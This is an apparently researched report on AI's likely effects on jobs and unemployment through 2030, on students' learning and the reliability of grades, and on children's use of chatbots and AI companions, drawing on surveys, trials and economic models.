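In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. These firms employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) that 56.1 per cent of business customers of Ramp, a payment card company, paid for AI in August 2026. This figure is higher partly because it is more recent. Ramp's customers are also more likely than the average firm to be young technology companies, and a business with just one AI subscription counts as a paying customer.

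A Gallup survey of employees in late 2025 found that about one in eight used AI at work every day and about half never did. None of these figures measures how much of the work AI does. To estimate that, Korinek and colleagues first calculate that by mid-2026 people were using AI for kinds of tasks that make up about 14 per cent of all work. They then assume that workers used it about one time in ten when such a task came up, so AI was used in about 1.4 per cent of work. The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, based on the fact that firms with AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time.

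### Does diffusion take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic effects will take decades. New methods and products can appear quickly, but people need time to learn to use the products, and organisations need much longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as a precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains in output came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories with a motor on each machine. In hospitals and other places where mistakes do serious harm, professionals and regulators also have good reasons to wait.

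Although chatbots gained users faster than personal computers did, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hours of use matter more than numbers of users. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. AI adoption among Ramp's customers rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, and Nolan reports that large businesses have struggled to fit AI into complex organisations. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks that, apart from coding agents, the AI companies haven't yet built a product that meaningfully raises most white-collar workers' productivity. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to spread more slowly than most people assume, although he expects the technology to keep improving very fast.

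But AI does not face the obstacle that held up electricity, since it runs on computers and software that offices already have. Amodei says his range of one to five years allows for slow adopters, because he expects AI to be technically able to do most jobs long before the five years are up. He predicts that start-ups will either help older companies adopt AI or take their customers. In the second case, jobs can be lost without anyone reorganising the older company, because its business goes to a rival that never hired staff for that work.

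Ramp's nearly flat figure cannot show how fast job losses could come, because a firm that goes from one subscription to a thousand agents still counts as one adopter. The depth of use matters more, and it could grow a great deal in a few years. Starting from 1.4 per cent of work in mid-2026, AI's share at the start of 2030 would be about 4 per cent if it doubled every 28 months, 12 per cent if it doubled every 14 months, and 30 per cent if it doubled every 9 or 10. Four years of data neither confirm nor refute a prediction about decades, but they do suggest that the speed will vary across the economy, since software firms are already reorganising around AI while many other firms have hardly begun.

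### From adoption to fewer jobs

Amodei told financial executives and journalists in May 2026 that companies adopting AI can do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, as Lichtenberg reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. By this rule, the farmers in his earlier example could produce at most ten times as much once machines did 90 per cent of the job. In an office, the remaining part may be small but hard to automate, such as signing off accounts or calming an angry client.

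Amodei thinks gaps in AI's abilities won't protect workers for long. A machine that makes widgets but can't load its own raw material may need a human loader for decades. But AI companies look for tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them, often within months. His example is early image generators, which drew hands with the wrong number of fingers until developers fixed the fault.

Firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave, so they have to make layoffs only when their need for staff falls faster than people leave. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, about 7 per cent of people in office, sales, managerial and professional jobs quit and become unemployed in a normal year, so weak hiring would probably come well before mass layoffs.

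The effect on total employment depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists measure how customers respond to prices by price elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent cut in price. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for a service, labour is the only cost, and competition halves the price. With an elasticity of 1, sales double and employment stays the same. With 0.5, sales rise by 41 per cent and employment falls by 29 per cent. With 1.5, employment grows by 41 per cent.

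As people get enough of a product, making it cheaper raises demand less. The economist James Bessen found that employment in the American textile, steel and car industries grew for decades while machines made workers far more productive, and fell only after most buyers had as much as they wanted. Demand for software may still have a long way to grow, but a company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap accountants become.

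Labour is also only part of most prices, and the AI itself costs money. In the freelance example above, the client's cost falls by only 14 per cent, but clients would have to commission 70 per cent more projects for freelancers to have as much work as before. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, which is good enough to replace people but doesn't make production cheap enough to create much new demand.

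Demand also takes time to grow. Cheaper legal advice creates work for lawyers only after people who have never used a lawyer learn they can afford one. People often cite cash machines as harmless to bank tellers, but Lichtenberg points out that teller employment fell sharply over the following two decades. Amodei himself warned at the May event that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so the disruption could come before the new demand.

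### From lost jobs to unemployment

A lost job adds to unemployment only while the person who held it is looking for another. Let *s* be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and *f* the share of unemployed people who find work each month. The unemployment rate, *u*, stops changing when as many people enter unemployment as leave it, so *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, which gives *u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*). The rates in this table are illustrative.

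| Monthly rate of job loss (*s*) | Monthly rate of finding work (*f*) | Unemployment (*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 28% | 4.1% |
| 1.5% | 28% | 5.1% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% |

The extra job losses add one percentage point to unemployment, and slower hiring adds nearly two more. The job-loss rate in the first row is close to the American average for 2010 to 2019, but the job-finding rate is higher than the 22 per cent a month that Korinek and colleagues report for those years. For an economy without AI, they use a job-finding rate of 23 per cent and set the job-loss rate at 0.92 per cent, below the measured average, so that their model produces the 3.8 per cent unemployment they take as normal.

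In a country with more than 160 million people in work, raising *s* from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent means roughly half a million extra job losses every month. That is about a hundred times the average monthly number of layoffs that American companies have blamed on AI since May 2023. Layoffs due to AI would therefore have to grow many times over to raise unemployment by one point, unless hiring slowed too. If the two rates did change, unemployment would respond quickly. At the rates in the last row, it would move halfway to its new level in about three months.

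The formula leaves out people who enter or leave the workforce, including graduates looking for a first job. It also treats all unemployed people alike, although a software engineer can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician. In the American data that Korinek and colleagues use, 19 per cent of those who found work after losing an office or professional job moved into another type of occupation, such as care, construction or transport. The share was 28 per cent for sales and office staff and only 10 per cent for managers and professionals. If AI reduces the number of professional jobs everywhere at once, the average finding rate will overstate how quickly professionals who lose their jobs can get back to work.

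### What happened to the telephone operators

Telephone exchanges are one of the few places where machines took over most of a common job quickly enough for historians to follow the workers they replaced. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young American women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross show in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940. Cities changed over at different times, so the two economists could compare cities that had just automated with those that had not.

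Automation removed most telephone operator jobs in a city, but it did not reduce employment among later groups of young women. They went into clerical work or lower-skilled services instead, sometimes in new kinds of jobs. But ten years later, women who were already operators when automation came were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

Nationally, the change was slow. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt them widely only around 1920 and did not replace its last manual exchange until the 1970s. In other research on AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the many parts of the business that depended on operators, from billing to the layout of the network. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this case as evidence that new technology spreads slowly, but the slow national pace did not help operators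 whose own exchange was automated.

When dial telephones replaced operators, young women who entered the workforce later still found work, but later entrants might not fare as well with AI. AT&T automated one city at a time and displaced one occupation, while offices and shops were hiring. AI agents can reach every city at once, and the clerical work that young women found instead in the 1920s and 1930s is now among the work most exposed to AI.

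### What the forecasters expect

Amodei first made his forecast about entry-level jobs in 2025, so its five-year period ends in 2030. He gives several reasons for expecting a break with the past, besides how quickly AI's weaknesses are being fixed. In about two years, AI has gone from barely writing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, which leaves workers little time to adjust. AI also affects many fields at once. Somebody who loses a junior job in finance would normally try consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI could affect those too. And because AI improves from the bottom of the ability range upwards, he fears that it will displace the people who find it hardest to retrain.

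His forecast may be less extreme for the whole economy than it sounds. He doesn't specify which jobs are entry-level. Office, sales, managerial and professional occupations employ 62 per cent of American workers. If a tenth of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of the entry-level ones would cut total employment by about 3 per cent. That would be a disaster for people leaving university, but it wouldn't necessarily raise unemployment to 1930s levels by itself.

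In a paper published by Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues use three scenarios for the start of 2030 to show how different assumptions lead to different results. "Cognitive" jobs in the table are those in the same office, sales, managerial and professional occupations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
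| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Even in the extreme scenario, where AI takes part in nearly half of cognitive work, cognitive employment falls by only about a fifth, because cheaper AI work leaves more money to spend on the tasks that people still do. Other occupations are short of staff, and their wages rise to a third above what they would have been without AI. Unemployment is still nearly 12 per cent because displaced office workers can't easily take those jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that moving to another type of occupation becomes about four times harder than it is now. They have no direct evidence for this assumption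 because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people.

The three scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, so a calm labour market in 2026 and 2027 would not rule out the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and when they put the median answers into their model, the result came close to the substantial scenario. Answers varied widely, with about 30 per cent of people expecting AI to save no time on a task that suits it and 49 per cent expecting it to at least halve the time.

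The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. As Nolan describes their case, explosive growth would require automation to spread far faster than it ever has and people to keep buying whatever AI made cheap. It would also require enough demand for all the new output, AI that improved itself through automated research, and no major AI-related cyber incidents that damaged trust and investment. Moll thinks AI insiders expect too much because they generalise from their own industry. If he is right, explosive growth is unlikely, but workers would not necessarily be safer, because too little demand for the output would both hold back growth and raise unemployment.

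The July 2026 statement by economists and AI researchers is a warning about what could happen within ten years. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released it, Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Within days, Axios reported that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. Acemoglu signed too, although his published estimate of AI's effect on output is slightly below the modest scenario. Signers evidently didn't have to believe that mass displacement was likely. A month before the statement, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Eight expected no change, five losses and three growth.

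### Why a recession could bring the losses forward

Korinek and colleagues leave recessions and financial crises out of their scenarios, but past automation has eliminated jobs mainly in downturns. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied American routine occupations, such as clerical and factory jobs that consist of repeated steps. They found that essentially all employment losses in these occupations since the mid-1980s happened in recessions, and that the jobs did not come back when the economy recovered.

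Managers have several reasons to wait for a slump before cutting jobs. Reorganising an office disrupts its work, which loses less business when orders are already down. Falling revenue makes savings urgent, and layoffs do less harm to a company's reputation when its competitors are cutting staff too. A technology can therefore spread through firms for years with little visible effect on employment before firms cut many jobs within eighteen months.

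Routine jobs are common in manufacturing, which recessions hit hard anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove that firms put off automating until a slump. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found better evidence in job advertisements. After the 2007–2009 recession, employers raised their skill requirements most in the American cities that had suffered most, and the higher requirements lasted well into the recovery. This suggests that the slump itself pushed firms to change how they worked.

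The low-hire, low-fire market of 2026 could therefore be a poor guide to the next recession. Firms that have bought AI and kept their staff would then have both the means and the motive to cut jobs. In the formula, *s* would rise while *f* fell, so displaced workers would be looking for jobs just when few employers were hiring.

AI could also cause the recession. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warns of an investment bubble in AI (Fortune, 2026). He thinks investors could lose their money even if the technology works, because competition among AI companies could drive profits to zero. There are some signs of such competition. According to Ramp figures cited by Nolan, the price businesses pay for a given amount of AI output fell by 41 per cent between March and September 2026, and Kharazian describes a price war.

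If investors pulled back, the first jobs lost would be in building and equipping data centres. Falling share prices would then lead wealthier households to spend less, and lenders with bad AI loans would lend less to other borrowers. After the dot-com boom ended in 2000, American unemployment rose from 3.9 per cent that December to 6.3 per cent in June 2003, even though internet use kept growing.

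The effect on jobs would depend on why investors pulled back. If AI had disappointed them, the country would have a recession, but firms would have less reason to automate. If AI had become too cheap to be profitable, every struggling firm could afford it during the slump. Stiglitz fears this combination of a burst bubble and AI continuing to displace workers, and thinks the United States has no policy framework for managing it.

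## Is AI weakening what students learn?

Students took up chatbots faster than firms did. They may learn less as a result, which would affect their abilities for decades. Essays and grades may also no longer measure what a student can do, even if students learn as much as before.

### How students use chatbots

The best international figures come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2025, 46 per cent of students in OECD countries used a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. About one in five used AI for schoolwork almost daily, and 14 per cent never or almost never did, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. In the United States, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 54 per cent of teenagers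 had used chatbots for schoolwork by autumn 2025, but only 10 per cent did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

A minority of British undergraduates let AI replace their writing, but that minority is growing quickly. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94 per cent had used generative AI for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The most common use was getting a concept explained, at 61 per cent. A quarter had edited AI-written text and put it into assessed work, and 12 per cent had put it in directly, up from 3 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025.

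Surveys probably understate this kind of use. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compared what students reported with their chat logs in an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. Of the students allowed to use AI, 17 per cent said that it had drafted text for them, but the logs showed that it had done so for 29 per cent.

### How offloading can weaken learning

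Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, does no harm when that work isn't what the student is trying to learn. A physics student who uses a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply. A student who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot and copies out the solution skips both the arithmetic and that decision. Some researchers call this "cognitive surrender", to distinguish it from using a tool for one step.

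People learn a method by trying to recall it, applying it, getting stuck and finding their mistake. The effort of recall strengthens memory. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students study a short passage in four sessions. Others studied it in one session and spent the other three writing down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had only studied remembered more. After a week, they remembered about 40 per cent of the passage, while those who had practised recall remembered about 61 per cent, although the students who had only studied had been more confident.

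A student who uses a chatbot can skip recalling the material and making mistakes. The student reads a clear solution, feels that it makes sense and hands in better homework than usual, so neither student nor teacher has any reason to worry. The gap in understanding appears only when the student has to work alone. By then the class may have moved on to a topic that builds on the one the student missed, which makes the chatbot even more tempting.

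AI may also change students' incentives to study. In Contractor and Reyes's mathematical model, a student divides effort between reading and writing, and both produce knowledge. If AI writes the essay, extra reading no longer improves the mark, so the student reads less as well as writing less. The model also includes an opposite effect, in which AI used as a tutor makes each hour of reading more productive. Experiments need to measure which effect is larger by testing students after their access to AI is removed.

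### What the trials found

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with a plain chat window running GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Another used the same model with instructions, partly written by teachers, to give hints and hold back the answer. A third had only books and notes. All the students then took an exam without help. The results below come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

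| Group | Practice problems solved, relative to books and notes | Later exam without AI, relative to books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Students with the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer. GPT-4 got about half of the problems wrong, so some students may also have learned faulty methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes at this level. Fewer mistakes would remove that part of the harm but make copying more rewarding. The guarded tutor prevented the loss, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems.

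Other AI tutors have done better. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard tested one on 194 physics students in a crossover trial, in which every student studied one topic with the AI at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. The tutor followed the lecturers' lesson plan, had the worked solutions in its instructions and went through them one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much from it as from the class, typically in less time. The effect was at least 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above about three-quarters of their classmates. But the trial covered only two lessons, and students took the tests straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

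In 2024, the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided secondary students through English exercises with Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers offered places at random. Students who were offered one scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and nearly a quarter of a standard deviation higher on English alone. The comparison group received no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time with a teacher.

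Ordinary ChatGPT can help too. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen half use AI. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. They scored 0.21 higher a week later, though this later gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rule-breaking during the first test may explain about a fifth of the first gain. Across 14 earlier experiments, the average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent range of 0.08 to 0.29.

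The students behaved differently from those in the Turkish study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. At Middlebury, 61 per cent of the AI users asked only for help with their own work, 27 per cent also had AI do some of it, and 9 per cent had AI do the work. The last group handed in better essays than students without AI, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better. This group was small and its members had chosen to work that way, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

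The Middlebury students also had the same amount of time whether or not they used AI, and those with ChatGPT spent less of it writing and more of it reading. At home, a student who finishes in ten minutes can stop working. The trials therefore suggest that AI helps when it explains and gives feedback while the student keeps working, especially where good teaching is scarce, and that it harms when it supplies answers to a student who is free to stop. The average of 0.19 largely reflects the first situation, because many of the trials tested specially designed tutors or supervised sessions.

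The study the press has quoted most often is less informative than any of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

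Critics point out that 54 people is a small sample for comparing so many brain signals, some of which will differ by chance. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote alone and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. Lower brain activity is also to be expected in people doing less of a task, and isn't a sign of damage. The failure to quote is stronger evidence, since people who can't remember their own argument probably didn't think much about it. But the study never tested whether anyone had learned less, and Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to write that AI makes people stupid.

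### Ten years of maths homework

Experiments last days or weeks, and the students know they are being watched. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. It compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and moving points on a graph. A change in the curriculum or in students' general ability should affect both types of problem.

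After ChatGPT's release, students spent less and less time on the word problems relative to the graph problems. By autumn 2025 the difference had reached 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among younger secondary pupils. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots. In a separate set of college placement tests, the difference appeared when students sat the test unsupervised but not when a person watched them.

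Students also seem to know less. In the supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems (95 per cent range: 2 to 44 per cent), which would lower a score of 60 per cent to about 53. In the unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent, which would raise the same score to about 74. It is hard to explain these opposite changes by anything except outside help.

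This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary, unsupervised use of AI reduces learning, but it is indirect. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the students whose study time they measured were not the ones who took the placement tests. The supervised result comes from only about 6,700 answers. The contrast with graph problems may also disappear soon, because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser.

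### What has happened to national test scores?

At the launch of the 2025 PISA results, the OECD's secretary-general announced the largest fall in reading scores between two rounds of the test (Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*). The table breaks down the change in the OECD average over ten years. Twenty points equal roughly a year of learning.

| Subject | 2015–2018 | 2018–2022 | 2022–2025 | Whole decade |
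|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −3 | −11 | −14 | −28 |
| Maths | +2 | −15 | −9 | −22 |

Students sat the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot have caused the first half of the decline in reading or most of the decline in maths. Reading scores peaked at 501 points in 2012 and had fallen to 466 by 2025, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026). Science scores fell from 2009 to 2022, then held steady while chatbots spread.

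American 15-year-olds' results show a similar mix. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that their reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, while their maths scores did not change significantly. If chatbots had already seriously damaged their maths skills, the maths scores ought to have fallen. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the country's own national test, reading scores fell a further two points between 2022 and 2024 among both nine-to-ten-year-olds and thirteen-to-fourteen-year-olds. The younger group hardly used chatbots for schoolwork, so the decline must have other causes as well.

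In PISA, students who use AI for particular tasks, such as summarising or drafting a text, score about 20 points lower in science than those who don't. If AI caused the whole gap and half of all students used it this way, the average science score would have fallen by about ten points after 2022, unless something else offset the drop. It did not fall, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the students, such as weaker students turning to AI more often. Weekly users who say that AI helps them learn score about the same as non-users.

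The fall in reading scores may have several other causes. Schleicher's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* mentions less reading for pleasure, digital distraction and rising absence from school. The pandemic closed schools between the 2018 and 2022 tests, but the OECD found no simple link between the length of the closures and later reading scores. Since 2022 the share of students who spend more than an hour a day on social media has grown by almost six percentage points. About 9 per cent of students now rush through texts and give quick wrong answers, nearly double the share in 2018.

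The effects of phones and AI are hard to separate because both can take the place of sustained reading, often on the same device. Schools that ban phones report less distraction, and nearly half of students in OECD countries now attend one, up from 34 per cent in 2022. But countries where bans spread most have not seen better results in science or reading. Reading results have fallen furthest since 2018 among children from wealthy families, according to the OECD's *Foreword*. These children also use AI more often, which is consistent with AI being a cause. However, their results may have fallen further because they started higher, and the comparison begins four years before ChatGPT was released.

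AI might have contributed a few points to the fall in reading scores since 2022, or almost none. National averages cannot show which is true. They would also miss a loss like the one found in the ALEKS records if it affected older students or only some skills.

### When grades stop showing what a student can do

The evidence for the second harm is clearer. A good grade is useful to an employer or a university because able students earn it more easily than others do. If anyone can hand in a good essay, the grade no longer separates able students from the rest, however much each has learned. This is happening in the ALEKS placement tests, where unsupervised scores rose while supervised ones fell. Most of the responses that Rismanchian and colleagues examined came from unsupervised tests, which colleges use to decide who can start a course for credit.

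Experienced markers often can't tell when AI has written a student's exam answers. In a test at the University of Reading in England, Peter Scarfe and colleagues created 33 fictitious psychology students and submitted unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home exams on their behalf. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to flag 94 per cent of the submissions and on average gave them higher grades than real students' work.

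The number of students who cheat is less certain. Surveys of American high school students find no more cheating than before ChatGPT, when it was already common. Surveys designed to make it easier for college students to confess find that 20 to 34 per cent have used AI to cheat, though perhaps only once. Sina Rismanchian and colleagues also studied how 70 undergraduates write. Some of them were on a philosophy course where a fifth of the students relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment. More than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

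Universities catch few of the students who cheat with AI. The Guardian found almost 7,000 proven cases of AI cheating at British universities in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier. In the student survey closest to that year, 3 per cent said they had put AI text directly into assessed work. That is about six students for every proven case, although some courses allow students to do this.

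Grades were becoming less reliable before AI. A committee at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that the number of new students with maths below high school level had risen nearly thirtyfold in five years. About a quarter of those in the most basic course had earned top marks in maths at school. The committee blamed the pandemic, grade inflation and the end of compulsory admissions tests. AI may now be making the problem worse.

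### Detectors, exams and school rules

Software that detects AI text has improved a great deal. OpenAI's detector, which it withdrew in 2023, caught only 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of essays by non-native speakers of English. An evaluation cited by Contractor and Reyes found that the best of four newer detectors almost never missed AI text or wrongly flagged human text.

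Even a low error rate matters when a university marks tens of thousands of essays. Suppose that AI wrote 100 essays out of 1,000. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 90 guilty students and 9 innocent ones. At its error rates, OpenAI's old detector would flag 26 guilty students and 81 innocent ones. A detector's percentage score is poor evidence at a disciplinary hearing, and no detector can identify an argument that a student took from a chatbot and wrote up in their own words.

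Many institutions have therefore gone back to watching students work. American campus shops reported sharp rises in sales of blue books, the paper booklets used for handwritten exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a global body, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating. The University of Sydney divides its assessments into supervised ones, which confirm what a student can do, and open ones, in which students may use AI. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65 per cent of British undergraduates said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI.

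Supervised exams make grades meaningful again, but they need rooms and staff that poorer colleges lack, and they cannot test whether a student can carry out a three-month research project. They also only partly solve the learning problem. A student who knows an exam is coming has a reason to practise without AI, but students in the Turkish trial used the chatbot as a crutch even though they had an exam in the same session.

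Rules on everyday use of AI still vary widely. New York City's schools banned ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later, while Estonia began giving chatbots to older secondary students in 2025. British undergraduates are evenly split on whether their university encourages them to use AI. About six in ten students in OECD countries say that teachers have asked them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. Frequent users who have had this practice do slightly better in science, but richer students get more of it, and the OECD finds no general link between the practice and scores after accounting for family background.

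Teachers' use of AI may also affect what students learn. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish trial, later ran another experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. According to FutureEd, an American education think tank, he suspects that teachers use AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, and don't check its output enough.

### How soon could the effects be felt?

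Lost learning spreads slowly through a population. By the end of 2030, people who turned 18 after ChatGPT's release will make up about eight of the 47 year groups aged 18 to 64. If AI caused the entire fall in maths scores since 2022, about half a school year, and all eight groups lost that much, the average person of working age would have lost about a month of schooling. The average loss would grow for decades if nothing changed, but it could not by itself disrupt a national economy or electorate by 2030.

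Employers of new graduates would notice much sooner, because nearly all their recruits belong to these year groups. Most Americans who finished a four-year degree in 2026 could use ChatGPT for almost all of it. If many of them lack basic skills, firms that already hire few entry-level workers will have another reason to prefer experienced staff or software.

Trust in qualifications could collapse faster, because employers and universities can change their minds within one recruitment season. Something similar has already happened with cover letters. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied them on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work. Before AI, employers favoured applicants who wrote a letter tailored to the job, because the effort was a sign of ability. Once AI could write such letters, employers gave them far less weight. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if letters carried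 no information, employers would hire the ablest fifth of applicants 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

Degrees are more reliable evidence of ability than cover letters because they combine dozens of marks, some from exams. Most English school-leavers get their grades mainly from supervised national exams, whereas American high school grades depend heavily on coursework. A serious loss of trust in unsupervised qualifications is therefore plausible before 2030, particularly for online degrees and courses graded on coursework. A general collapse is unlikely as long as institutions can move assessment back into the exam hall within a year or two. Where they don't, employers will probably rely more on personal contacts and the names of famous universities. That would hurt able students who have neither, and give them good reason for the lasting discontent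 of grade 1.

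## What happens when children grow up with chatbots and AI toys?

Teenagers use chatbots for homework and also tell them about quarrels and low moods. Small children play with toys that talk back, and parents ask chatbots about their worries or use them to keep a child busy. Researchers have measured how common many of these uses are, but they know far less about the effects on children's development, partly because most of the relevant experiments were done on adults.

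### How many children confide in chatbots?

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but many children start earlier. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The survey found that 36 per cent of nine-year-olds, 55 per cent of 11-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds had used one. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online.

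Estimates of how many young people turn to AI for company or comfort vary from 12 to 72 per cent, mainly because surveys asked different questions. The lowest comes from McClain and colleagues, who surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports the highest, from a 2025 survey that counted anyone who had tried an AI companion even once. Three other surveys fall in between: *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people, described in Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

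| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13–17 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure* | Americans aged 12–21 | Used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| Gallup, in Gault | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | American AI users aged 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
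| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Used an AI companion at least once | 72% |

How often children discuss their feelings with AI matters more than whether they have ever done so. In the March 2026 survey of 1,204 children, 13 per cent of AI users discussed their feelings with AI every week or more often, which is about 11 per cent of all children aged 9 to 17. With a personal problem, 56 per cent of all children would go first to a trusted adult, 32 per cent to a friend and 5 per cent to a chatbot. The United States has roughly 38 million children aged 9 to 17, so 5 per cent is nearly two million. Among children who often feel lonely, 14 per cent would go to a chatbot first.

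In early 2025, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for mental health advice, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*. In the later survey in the table, the share had risen to nearly one in five, and 63 per cent of those users had told nobody about it, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026).

Parents often don't know what their children use. In May 2025, 8 per cent of American parents of children up to age 12 told the Pew Research Center that their child used chatbots. In 2026, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds told the Youth AI Safety Institute that they had used one. The later date and higher ages explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

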